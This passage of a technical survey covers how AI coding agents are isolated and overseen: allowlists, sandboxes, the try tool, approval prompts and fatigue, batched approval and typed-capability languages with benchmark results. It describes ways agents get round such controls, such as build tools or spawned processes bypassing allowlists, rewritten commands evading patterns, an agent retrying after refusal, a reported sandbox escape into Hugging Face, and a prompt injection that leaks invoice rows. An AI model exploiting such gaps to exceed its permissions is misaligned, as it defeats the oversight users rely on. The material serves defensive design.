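`requestExecPermission(Set("git"))` permits one program with any arguments, so it can't allow `git diff` without also allowing `git clean`. TACIT's strict mode blocks file-handling commands such as `cat` and `rm`, which pushes agents towards the library's own file functions.

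The safety of a list of permitted programs depends on what those programs can do, and many can run other code. One example in TACIT's interface permits `pip` and `python`, which together can install and run almost anything. Odersky and colleagues suggest `sbt`, Scala's build tool, as a safe entry, but it runs Scala code from the project's build files, so an agent that can edit those files can use it to run any code.

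Deno's `--allow-run=git` works the same way. Deno's *Security and permissions* warns that the new process doesn't inherit the script's restrictions, and advises users to treat permission to start programs as equivalent to full access. A script allowed to start `deno` can start a second copy with every permission. If a script can write to the folder that holds an allowed program, it can replace the program, so Deno advises against granting both permissions.

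### Rules that match command text

Many coding agents match the whole command line against patterns. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(git log *)` allows every `git log` command but not `git clean`. Claude Code also splits a combined command and checks each part.

Anthropic calls patterns that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile". A rule that forbids a program matches the command as Claude usually writes it, but a command written differently can start the same program. Zhou and colleagues report that a bug in Claude Code let commands bypass such rules in March 2026.

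Even a pattern that matches a command perfectly controls only whether the command starts. Slides on agent permissions from UT Austin make this point and describe patterns that forbid commands as guardrails against accidents. This is fair because a model that runs a harmful command by accident is unlikely to write it in an unusual form. Zhou and colleagues add that users think about files rather than commands. Someone who wants an agent to edit only one folder has to translate that into a list of commands.

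### Limits on a whole process

An operating system can limit a process's access to files and the network, whatever language the program is written in. Most isolation products use one of three methods, which differ in how much the isolated program shares with the host. The *kernel* in the table is the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices.

| Method | Example | What separates the program from the host |
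|---|---|---|
| operating-system sandbox | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | rules that the shared kernel enforces |
| container | Docker | a separate view of files and processes, on the shared kernel |
| small virtual machine | Firecracker | a kernel of its own |

A program in a container can escape through a bug in the kernel it shares with the host. A program in a virtual machine would also have to break through the software that runs the machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) therefore ranks small virtual machines above containers, but leaves open how they compare with Seatbelt. None of these methods is certain to contain a program. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

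Claude Code has an operating-system sandbox for shell commands and every process they start. By default, sandboxed commands and processes can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The first connection to a new internet domain needs approval. These limits apply no matter how the model writes the command.

The sandbox's other defaults are weaker, according to Anthropic:

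- It is off until the user turns it on.
- If a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside, subject to the permission rules.
- Local tool servers run outside it with the user's full access.

Settings can change the first three. For the last, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Most respondents came from Prasakis's own university and professional circle, so the figure is only a rough indication of how common sandboxing is.

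An operating system can also restrict the model's own process. TACIT sends confidential text to a local model that the user has to trust, and llamafile is one program that can run such a model. By default on Linux, llamafile's server can't open outgoing connections, write files or start programs, according to its *Security* page. But llamafile skips these limits when the model runs on a graphics processor, as most production models do. On macOS and Windows, it logs that the sandbox is unavailable and runs without it.

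Process limits can't express rules about an application's data. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a company that must never send one customer's data to another. The operating system has no record of which customer the text in a message belongs to, whereas labels in the language can carry that information.

### Holding back a command's changes with try

A sandbox that blocks a write may leave a command half finished. The Linux tool `try` instead lets the command finish but holds back its changes. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues presented `try` at the systems conference OSDI in 2026, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*.

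Suppose the code action has written a shell script, `tidy.sh`, that reorganises the contracts folder. The user runs `try sh tidy.sh`:

1. try creates an empty folder for the changes. It then lays this folder over the real files with OverlayFS, a Linux feature that shows several folders as one.
2. It starts the script in new *namespaces*, which give a process its own view of the files and of other processes. This doesn't need administrator rights.
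3. The script reads the real files, but everything it writes goes into the change folder.
4. When the script ends, try lists the changes and asks whether to apply them.
5. If the user agrees, try moves the changed files into place and carries out the deletions. If not, the real files stay as they were. The user can also accept some changes and reject others.

The table shows the third step for three files:

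| What the script does | What it finds if it looks again | In the change folder | In the real folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewrites `a.txt` | the new text | the new `a.txt` | the old `a.txt` |
| deletes `b.txt` | no file | a marker that hides `b.txt` | `b.txt` |
| creates `table.txt` | the table | `table.txt` | no such file |

The script can read back its own changes, so it behaves as it would in a real run. A simple dry-run handler can't ensure this. A later command can build on changes that nobody has accepted yet. Other options discard all changes automatically, hide chosen files from the command or disconnect it from the network.

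Lamprou and colleagues show the benefit of try with a script, written by a language model, that is supposed to clean up its own folder. When a user starts it from certain directories, the script gets a path wrong and deletes every file the user has permission to delete. Under try, the user sees `/home` and `/etc` listed as deleted, and the default answer is to reject the changes.

As with YoloFS, rejecting the file changes doesn't take back anything the script has already sent over the network. The user can switch off the network beforehand, but then commands that need to download something fail. Students who ran whole agent sessions under `try` still found it useful, partly because much of the agents' network use was read-only.

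Accepting only some changes can also cause trouble, for example if the user keeps a new file but rejects the folder it belongs in, so try warns the user in such cases. Lamprou and colleagues designed try to guard against accidents and exclude malicious programs written to get around it. Running hostile code safely requires a stronger boundary outside try.

### What try costs

Lamprou and colleagues measured 25 workloads, five for each of five uses:

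| Use | Running time under try |
|---|---|
| file-handling scripts that ChatGPT wrote | 1.1 to 1.9 times the normal time |
| scripts for which try also records which steps depend on each other | 1.0 to 1.7 times |
| commits to code repositories that contain a malicious script | 1.0 to 1.3 times |
| recording what common Unix commands read and write | 1.7 to 8.3 times |
| dry runs | 4.9 to 82.6 times the command's own dry-run option |

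The last row makes try look worse than it is, because a built-in dry run skips the real work and takes 0.03 seconds on average, while try does the work and then discards it, which takes 0.26 seconds. Even a command that does nothing takes about 0.17 seconds under try because of the set-up. That delay would matter little for an agent that waits several seconds for each model answer, but it would add up in a program that starts thousands of short commands.

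try was also between 1.1 and 225.7 times faster than Docker. This comparison favours try, because the Docker runs had to copy the input into a container and the results back out. A container can use a shared folder instead and avoid the copying, but then its changes reach the real files immediately.

For each workload, Lamprou and colleagues found that checksums of the whole filesystem were the same after a normal run as after a run under `try` with the changes applied. In the third group, the malicious script tried to copy the machine's list of user accounts into the project's README file. `try` hid the list from the script, and the commits otherwise went through as usual. In the dry runs, `try` reported changes that were left out by the dry-run option of `rsync`, a tool for copying files.

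### Deciding on a call before it runs

try reports what a command did, but an agent has to choose a tool before the tool has done anything. It usually relies on a description by the tool's developer, which may be incomplete. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool that promises to write text to a file. It does so, but it also reports the length of the text to a metrics service, which may be unacceptable for a company's private code.

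Their hybrid approach combines an analysis of the tool's code with small sandboxes inside it:

1. The tool's developer replaces each operation that has an effect with a sandboxed version. For example, the sandboxed file write takes an extra argument that lists the permitted folders.
2. An analyser reads the tool's code and produces a *synopsis*, a list of the effects that each input can reach. It also checks that the code can't alter the sandbox settings.
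3. The tool server sends the synopsis to the agent's program when the two connect.
4. Before each call, the agent's program compares the synopsis with the user's policy. It refuses the call if the policy forbids an effect, or if an effect needs a narrower limit and has no sandbox.
5. If it allows the call, it sends along the sandbox settings for that call. The sandbox then checks the actual path during the run.

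For the file-writing tool, the synopsis is:

```
input(path)    -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(net:write)
```

The third line exposes the metrics report. If the policy forbids network use for private code, the agent's program blocks the call before the tool sends anything. The second step resembles an effect row but also links each effect to an input. The fifth step adds a check on the actual file, which effect rows lack.

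Adam and colleagues tested a prototype for tools written in Rust. They used three scenarios, each with an intended version and a version that went wrong. In the faulty versions, the agent saved a key in the wrong folder, a tool sent hidden metrics, or the agent published a project that contained a secret key. They recorded the agent's sessions and replayed them under four kinds of protection:

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Faulty versions blocked |
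|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| one fixed sandbox around the tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| code analysis without sandboxes | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| hybrid approach (code analysis and small sandboxes) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a change that the user wanted to make to a settings file. Code analysis alone also blocked the change, because it couldn't determine which files the tool would write to. In the publishing scenario, the hybrid prototype could hide the file containing the key from Git and still let Git publish the rest.

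These results show that the parts work together, but six cases chosen by the designers can't show how often the hybrid approach would make mistakes in daily use. The test also depended on somebody having supplied the right policy for every call. A full version would need a way to prove that a remote server runs the code that the analyser read.

Shell commands remain a problem here too, because the analysis covers only the Rust code. The prototype runs each command under `try` and checks the changes against the policy when the command exits. It sends the command's network traffic through a filter that allows only certain domains. The filter can't distinguish reading a post on a social network from publishing one, since both use the same domain. Refusing a call late in a task also leaves the effects of earlier calls in place. Adam and colleagues suggest grouping calls into transactions that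 take effect together or not at all, but they haven't built this.

### The last line under two layers

The code action on line 5 of the contracts script has to print a table of changed clauses. Suppose it uses Git to compare two versions of a contract. With Monty, Pydantic's Python interpreter, as the language layer, the host could offer one narrow function:

```python
files = sorted(Path("contracts").glob("*.txt"))

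def compare(old: int, new: int) -> str:
    return run_confined(["git", "diff", "--no-index", files[old], files[new]])

sandbox.feed_run(answer.code, inputs={"count": len(files)},
                 external_lookup={"compare": compare})
```

`run_confined` stands for any function that runs a command in an operating-system sandbox and returns its output. Here the command can read the contracts and the files Git needs to run, but it can't write anything or use the network. The model's code selects two contracts by number but can't set the program, its options or a path.

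Either layer alone would leave gaps. With only Monty, `compare` would start Git with the user's full access. If there were only an operating-system sandbox, the whole script would run as ordinary Python, and the sandbox would have to let it read the contracts, contact the model provider and write `summary.md`, because lines 2 to 4 do those things.

| What goes wrong | Monty alone | Operating-system sandbox alone |
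|---|---|---|
| the code action opens a private key | stops it | stops it |
| the code action overwrites `summary.md` | stops it | allows it, because line 4 needs that access |
| the code action sends the contracts to the model provider a thousand times | stops it | allows it, because line 3 needs that connection |
| Git's settings make it start another program, which deletes a contract | allows it | stops it, if the folder is read-only |
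| the table is wrong | allows it | allows it |

Together, the two layers stop everything except the wrong table. `run_confined` covers only Git, so a bug in Monty could still give the code action the user's permissions. To limit that damage, the host must also run Monty's worker process in an operating-system sandbox. Neither layer labels the contract text that `compare` returns, so restricting where that text may go next would require information-flow control.

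Some products now include the outer layer. In April 2026, OpenAI added sandboxes to its Agents SDK, a library for building agents, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* reported. The program that manages the agent runs separately from the code the model writes, and keeps passwords and keys out of that code's environment. Developers can supply their own sandbox or use one of seven providers, including Cloudflare, E2B and Vercel. They describe the agent's workspace in a manifest that lists its input files and output folders. If a container fails, the SDK can restore the agent's saved state in a new one.

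Keeping a key outside the sandbox stops the model's code from copying it, but the code can still send the managing program requests that use the key. The managing program therefore still has to filter those requests.

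## Asking a person before an action

Under default isolation, programmers grant some access in the code and operators grant more at launch, but neither can foresee everything an agent will need. When the agent needs access that neither has granted, the program has to stop and ask the user. These questions are the part of isolation that users notice. ETAS, the agent language from the section on handlers, can prove that a program asks before it writes, but it can't prove that anyone reads the question.

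### Approval fatigue

The simplest rule is to ask about every effect, but it works badly. The program stops at each question until somebody answers, so an agent left alone for an hour may spend most of that time waiting. Nearly all the questions concern harmless actions, so people get used to answering yes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These high rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

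In a test that Anthropic ran through a research vendor, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt asking them to approve a plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

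A survey by researchers outside the company supports the same conclusion. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without looking closely. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was higher among developers who knew of a security incident or a risky practice involving agents (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%), so warning people is unlikely to be enough.

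Many users turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the paper on the YoloFS filesystem, analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts with too little information contributed to 31.

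### Settling questions in advance

With a sandbox, the user gets fewer permission prompts, because commands can run freely inside its boundary and need approval only to reach something outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure accidents, and an agent can still delete any file inside the boundary without asking.

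Anthropic's auto mode uses a model instead of a person to answer most permission requests. The model checks the user's messages and the agent's actions, and blocks actions it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test with paid testers. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond Claude's instructions.

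Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. It's probably better than a person who approves requests without reading them, but it checks each action separately and doesn't limit what the code can access. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Quasar's batched approval

Quasar, the language that separates internal code from external calls, can ask fewer questions without permitting anything extra. Mell and colleagues call the method batched approval. In outline, it works like this:

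```
repeat:
    run internal code as far as it will go
    ready = all external calls whose arguments are known
    if ready is empty: return the result
    ask the user about everything in ready, in one question
    if the user refuses: stop the program
    start all the calls in ready and wait for their results
```

Suppose a code action asks a model about three contracts and saves the answers:

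```python
q = "What changed in this contract?"
a = ask(q, text1)
b = ask(q, text2)
c = ask(q, text3)
write_file("summary.md", (a, b, c))
```

An ordinary Python interpreter stops at the first `ask` and can't reach the second until the first has returned. If every external call needs approval, the user gets four questions. Quasar needs two:

| Round | Ready | Still waiting | Question to the user |
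|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the three `ask` calls | `write_file`, which needs `a`, `b` and `c` | May the program send these three contracts to the model? |
| 2 | `write_file` | nothing | May it write this text to `summary.md`? |

With batching, the number of questions equals the length of the longest chain of calls in which each call needs the previous one's result. For 30 contracts there would still be two questions, compared with 31 without batching. If every `ask` included the previous answer in its prompt, the chain would include every call and batching would save nothing.

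A call is ready only when all its arguments have values, so the second question can show the exact text that the program will write. The user can't approve part of a batch, though, so someone who objects to sending one of the three contracts has to stop the whole program.

Mell and colleagues compared Quasar with Python on three sets of tasks. Both versions of each program made the same external calls.

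| Tasks | Share of tasks where batching was possible | Fewer questions on those tasks | Fewer questions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA: questions about everyday photos | 50% | 53% | 26% |
| AgentDojo: office tasks | 57% | 44% | 26% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: 80 research questions, each with about 100 documents | – | – | 97% |

How much batching saves depends heavily on the program. The BrowseComp-Plus programs passed many documents to a model independently, which suits batching. It made no difference in about half of the GQA and AgentDojo tasks.

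Models had to avoid Python features such as classes, and the share of correct programs fell slightly, from 71.8% to 71.4% on GQA and from 64.5% to 63.4% on AgentDojo. When models received the compiler's error messages and tried again, they were more accurate than with ordinary Python on both benchmarks.

These figures cover only programs that ran successfully in Quasar, and they are based on a person having to approve every external call, even a question to an image model about a photo. If a host allowed such calls in advance, there would be fewer questions to eliminate. Mell and colleagues measured only the number of questions, not how carefully people would read a batch of them.

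### Acting first and undoing later

The user can also check an action after it has happened. Patil, Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *GoEx* in April 2024, arguing that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that will produce it. Their runtime would carry out the action, show the result and let the user undo it. Before deleting an email, for instance, it could keep a copy. Storing every earlier state would take a lot of storage, so they suggested grouping actions and saving the state only at certain points, called commits.

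When an action cannot be undone, Patil and colleagues instead limit the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

| Action | Can the host undo it? |
|---|---|
| change or delete a file | yes, if it kept the old version |
| delete an email | yes, if it kept a copy |
| post a message in a team chat | it may be able to delete the message, but people may have read it |
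| send an email | at most for a short time |
| make a payment | not by itself, because the money is now in someone else's hands |
| read a secret into the model's conversation | no |
| send a contract to a model provider | no, and the call has already cost money |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if undoing it would take too many resources. Support for undo is rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

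YoloFS holds back file changes for review but asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. It also shows the agent what each command changed. In eight of the 11 tasks with hidden damage, Claude noticed the damage and restored an earlier state without involving the user. In the other three it accepted the changes, including one where a deployment script had deleted the source folder.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. OpenAI's Codex also needed 0.4, because it runs commands in a sandbox first and asks the user only when a command has to run outside the sandbox.

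*Cordon* (Dong, 2026) extends the idea beyond files by holding back external effects, such as outgoing messages, until it has checked the whole task. This works for an email at the end of a task, but not for a call whose answer the program needs to continue. In the contracts example, the host could therefore hold back the file write, but it must get permission for the model calls before they run.

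### What a question should contain

Many approval prompts show only the command. Zhou and colleagues give an example from Claude Code, a long one-line command that changes folder, edits a settings file, runs a test script and saves a log. The user mainly needs to know that it will change `config/client.json` and run a script. Short commands can be just as uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the file contains.

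YoloFS asks the user at the time of access, so it doesn't have to guess what a command will do. If a build script tries to read the user's private key, the filesystem pauses it and shows the path, the operation and the process name. The user's answer can become a rule for that path that applies to every command. This coverage matters because agents try another approach after a refusal. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests and couldn't tell whether the agent's next approach still respected the limit.

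A request that names only the resource may not tell the user enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes it copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the user can spot the problem only by learning where the file's contents came from.

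Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each decided on six harmful and six legitimate requests:

| The prompt shows | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| also the user's original instruction and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
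| the same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the user learns from the statement in the last row that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and will go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

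A runtime with information-flow labels already tracks where data came from, so it could show this when asking a person to approve an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends also showing whether the action can be undone, which is harder to find out. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), the standard tool descriptions in MCP, the protocol for offering tools to models, can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but have no place for how to reverse an action, what that would cost or how long it remains possible.

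For the three model calls and the file write, the two questions could be:

```
Send to the model provider: v1.txt, v2.txt, v3.txt
    confidential; cannot be undone

Replace summary.md with the text below
    based on: v1.txt, v2.txt, v3.txt; the old version is kept
```

An "always allow" button also needs to be precise about what it permits. *Options, Not Clicks* compared an ordinary button, which gave permanent permission for a whole tool, with one that limited each permission to a particular boundary, such as a folder.

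### One large question or many small ones

In the tester study, people caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen, which supports asking less often. People also seem to take larger questions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Someone may reject a plan simply to get a different approach, though, which weakens the comparison. It also doesn't show that people would find one dangerous item in a long list.

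Some evidence suggests that people might miss a harmful action when they review several actions together. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and YoloFS leaves this kind of review for the end of a session. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who had a complete log of up to 12 steps still approved about a third of the harmful requests. None of these studies gave people the same actions in batches of different sizes, so the best batch size is unknown.

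A list of similar calls can probably be shortened safely when the user is asked to approve them. Thirty requests to send contracts from one folder to one provider can appear as a single line, as long as any request that differs from the others gets its own line. With Quasar's 97% reduction in approval prompts on BrowseComp-Plus, the user of a program with 100 external calls would see about three prompts, each covering some 33 calls. A user who finds one bad call among them can refuse it only by ending the run, so a busy user has a reason to approve it anyway.

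## What isolation costs the people and models that write the code

Approval prompts take up a user's time while a program runs. Isolation also takes effort earlier, when a person or a model writes the program and has to state what each part may do.

### The contracts script in four versions

The four versions below share one notation, close to Scala's, and differ only in how they isolate code. `ask` calls a model, and `run` compiles the model's code and runs it on the contract texts. Without isolation, the script has ten lines:

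```
def load(folder: String): List[String] =                       // 1
  listFiles(folder).map(readFile)                              // 2
def summarise(texts: List[String]): String =                   // 3
  ask("Summarise what changed.", texts)                        // 4
def save(summary: String): Unit =                              // 5
  writeFile("out/summary.md", summary)                         // 6
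val texts = load("contracts")                                  // 7
save(summarise(texts))                                         // 8
val code = ask("Write code that prints the changes.", texts)   // 9
run(code, texts)                                               // 10
```

With launch flags like Deno's, the script stays as it is, and whoever starts it adds three flags:

```
start --allow-read=contracts --allow-write=out --allow-net=api.example.com report
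```

With effect types, four lines change. Three functions declare a row, and `run` gets an upper limit for the model's code:

```
def load(folder: String): List[String] ! {read} =              // 1
def summarise(texts: List[String]): String ! {model} =         // 3
def save(summary: String): Unit ! {write} =                    // 5
run(code, texts, limit = {print})                              // 10
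```

With tracked capabilities, seven lines change, and line 8 becomes two lines:

```
def load(folder: String)(using FileSystem): List[String] =         // 1
def summarise(texts: List[String])(using ModelAccess): String =    // 3
def save(summary: String)(using FileSystem): Unit =                // 5
val texts = requestFileSystem("contracts") { load("contracts") }   // 7
val summary = requestModel(1) { summarise(texts) }                 // 8
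requestFileSystem("out") { save(summary) }                         // new
val code = requestModel(1) {
  ask("Write code that prints the changes.", texts) }              // 9
run(code, texts, console)                                          // 10
```

`requestModel(1)` permits one model call, and the `console` capability can only print. The model's code can't request a folder for itself, because `requestFileSystem` needs an `IOCapability` and `run` doesn't pass one to that code.

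| Version | Lines changed | Annotations added | What the three functions can reach | What the model's code can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no isolation | 0 | 0 | everything | everything |
| launch flags | 0 | 3, outside the script | both folders and one host | the same |
| effect types | 4 | 4 | any file, or any number of model calls | print |
| tracked capabilities | 7, plus 1 new line | 8 | one folder or one model call each | print |

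Tracked capabilities need twice as many annotations as effect types, but they limit each function to one folder or one call. Both counts are low because none of the three functions calls another. A function `report` that called all three would need three effects in its row, or a `using` clause for both kinds of capability.

A compiler that infers effects would supply three of the four effect annotations, but not the limit on line 10, because somebody has to decide what the model's code should be allowed to do.

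Some languages require programmers to write much more. In Nexus, a function that uses the network must list that permission in a `require` clause, and every argument needs a label. Nexus' *Design* argues that models handle code well when everything relevant is written at the spot, and badly when they have to look elsewhere. Its logging example takes 15 lines to print one message, which takes one line in Python. For the same reason, Nexus leaves out handlers that can restart the rest of a program, so a Nexus handler can't try several model answers in turn, though it can fake a file write. *Design* supports its argument with examples but doesn't measure whether models make fewer mistakes in the longer code.

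Someone also has to write the library that such a script uses. Odersky and colleagues say the shared part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala. Each field of work, such as airline bookings, needs a few hundred more lines of typed wrappers around its tools. At 300 lines per field, a company with ten fields would write about 4,000 lines, including the shared part.

Much of that work replaces writing tool descriptions. An ordinary agent needs one for every tool, written in JSON (a text format for structured data), and TACIT's wrappers are about as long. A model can draft the wrappers from the descriptions for a person to review. Only the shared part requires someone who understands capture checking.

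### TACIT against ordinary tool calls

In an ordinary tool call, the model names one tool and its arguments, and the agent program runs it. Odersky and colleagues compared this with TACIT on τ²-bench, where agents help simulated customers change flights or return goods. They gave the models a typed Scala function for each tool and ran every task ten times:

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT | Snippets retried, airline | Snippets retried, retail |
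|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 1.58% | 0.32% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% | 1.43% | 0.33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% | 7.93% | 1.57% |

TACIT did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. The smallest gains could be chance, but with all six in the same direction, writing Scala is unlikely to have hurt the results. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to the compiler's error messages and the typed results. For example, a tool that looks up a booking returns a `Reservation` whose fields the compiler can check, instead of the JSON an ordinary tool would return. When the compiler rejected a snippet, the model needed between 1.06 and 1.39 retries on average, and each check took less than a second.

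These figures measure the effect of types more than the effect of capabilities. A typical tool function in the test, `cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation`, takes no capability, so the models mostly wrote ordinary typed Scala.

SWE-bench Lite is a closer test because agents repaired real software projects using TACIT's functions for files and commands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of the 300 tasks with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five tasks. Odersky and colleagues suspect that repair work relies on shell habits that don't translate well into TACIT's functions. The recurring compiler errors they saw involved missing values and unescaped dollar signs, not permissions.

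### LACUNA on the same benchmark

Zhao and colleagues also gave models typed Scala functions and tested them on τ²-bench, with a very different result. They used 392 tasks in four domains and ran each task once:

| Domain | DeepSeek V4 Flash, tool calls | DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tool calls | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9% | 58.8% | 52.6% | 43.9% |
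| Airline | 75.5% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Telecom | 100.0% | 88.6% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| Telecom workflow | 95.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
| All 392 tasks | 90.0% | 76.0% | 33.2% | 29.1% |

DeepSeek solved about 55 fewer tasks with LACUNA than with tool calls and did worse in every domain, by 22 points in retail, so the table doesn't support the paper's description of its 76.0% as "on par" with tool calls. Gemini's totals are closer, but largely because it failed most telecom tasks with either method. On airline tasks, it scored 18 points lower with LACUNA. Each task was run only once, so a difference as small as Gemini's 3.5-point gain may be due to chance, but DeepSeek's 55-task gap is too large to explain that way.

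The compiler rejected far more code than in TACIT's tests:

| Model | Tasks | Code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | BrowseComp-Plus research questions | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | τ²-bench, retail | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | τ²-bench, retail | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | τ²-bench, telecom | 89% |

DeepSeek averaged 0.7 retries per question on the research questions, two-thirds of which needed none, and 7.1 per task on retail tasks. Each retry requires another model answer and another compiler run, so a high rejection rate makes the program slow and expensive even when it eventually succeeds.

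Rejected code can't fully explain the lost tasks, though. Gemini lost 8.7 points in retail, where the compiler accepted nearly everything it wrote. In telecom, where the compiler rejected 89% of what it wrote, Gemini lost only 0.9 points, because it solved few of those tasks with tool calls either. Some of the loss probably comes from code that compiles but does the wrong thing.

Zhao and colleagues also state that type checking "adds no accuracy cost" on BrowseComp-Plus, where DeepSeek answered 27.1% of 830 questions correctly. They give no result for ordinary tool calls on that benchmark, so the accuracy without the checks is unknown.

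The most likely reason for the contrast with TACIT is the length of the conversations. In TACIT, an ordinary agent program keeps the conversation, and the model writes a snippet when it needs a tool. In LACUNA, every customer message starts a new `agent` call in a shared Scala session. The model's code has to combine earlier variables with new tool results and the company's rules. Zhao and colleagues describe this as more error-prone than research code and suggest that a conventional loop may manage a long conversation better.

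Results on AgentDojo, where the user makes a single request, fit this explanation. With the same two models, LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of eight comparisons, by about 2 to 7 points. It also let through eight of 1,898 attacks, while TACIT let through one. But the two papers used different models on τ²-bench, and Zhao and colleagues switched off reasoning for both methods, so no experiment has isolated the effect of conversation length.

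A LACUNA program can avoid repeated model calls and compilation by asking for a function instead of a value. For example, a call with the type `Int => String` and the task "convert to Roman numerals" makes the model write a converter once, which the program can then use thousands of times.

### Quasar's restricted Python

The designers of Quasar avoided teaching models a new language. In raw Quasar code, the call to `find` from the image example looks like this:

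```
('call', (79,), 77, (76, 78))
```

Mell and colleagues found that models struggle to directly write code in which numbers stand for variables and functions, so they have models write restricted Python instead. An instruction in the prompt is often enough to keep a large model within the restrictions.

They compared three ways of getting programs from GPT-5, on 1,000 photo questions (GQA) and 93 office tasks (AgentDojo). They also tried a much smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, on 100 photo questions:

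| Approach | Programs that ran, GQA | Programs that ran, AgentDojo | Correct, GQA | Correct, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary Python | 99.6% | 76.3% | 71.8% | 64.5% |
| restricted Python | 97.9% | 82.8% | 71.4% | 63.4% |
| restricted Python, with the compiler's errors sent back | 99.5% | 89.2% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| small model, restricted Python | 92% | – | 65% | – |
| small model after extra training | 99% | – | 71% | – |

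GPT-5 wrote correct programs for 60 of AgentDojo's 93 tasks in ordinary Python, 59 under the restriction, and 63 when error messages were also sent back. The gain from error messages looks larger than it is, because the ordinary Python programs got no second chance. A fair comparison would send Python's errors back too, but that would mean running faulty programs, with the risk shown in the bank-balance example. Quasar's compiler reports its errors before anything runs.

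Mell and colleagues trained the small model further on 900 programs that GPT-5 had written. This training brought it almost to GPT-5's level on the photo questions, which suggests that a company with a cheap model and a narrow set of tasks can remove most of the difficulty through training.

### Error messages and unfamiliar languages

Compiler errors help models because they are specific. Tan and colleagues cite an agent-assisted rewrite at GitHub that produced 8,678 compiler errors in Rust. Of these, 84% were mechanical mistakes with names, types or traits (Rust's interfaces). A model can usually fix such a mistake from the message alone.

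*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) measured the effect of giving models a compiler. The share of programs that compiled rose from 18% to 97.4% for a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters, and by 33 percentage points for one with 30 billion. Correctness improved less, with wrong solutions to the hardest of three problems falling from nine to five. Error messages are therefore far more reliable at getting a program to compile than at making it correct, as LACUNA's lost tasks also suggest.

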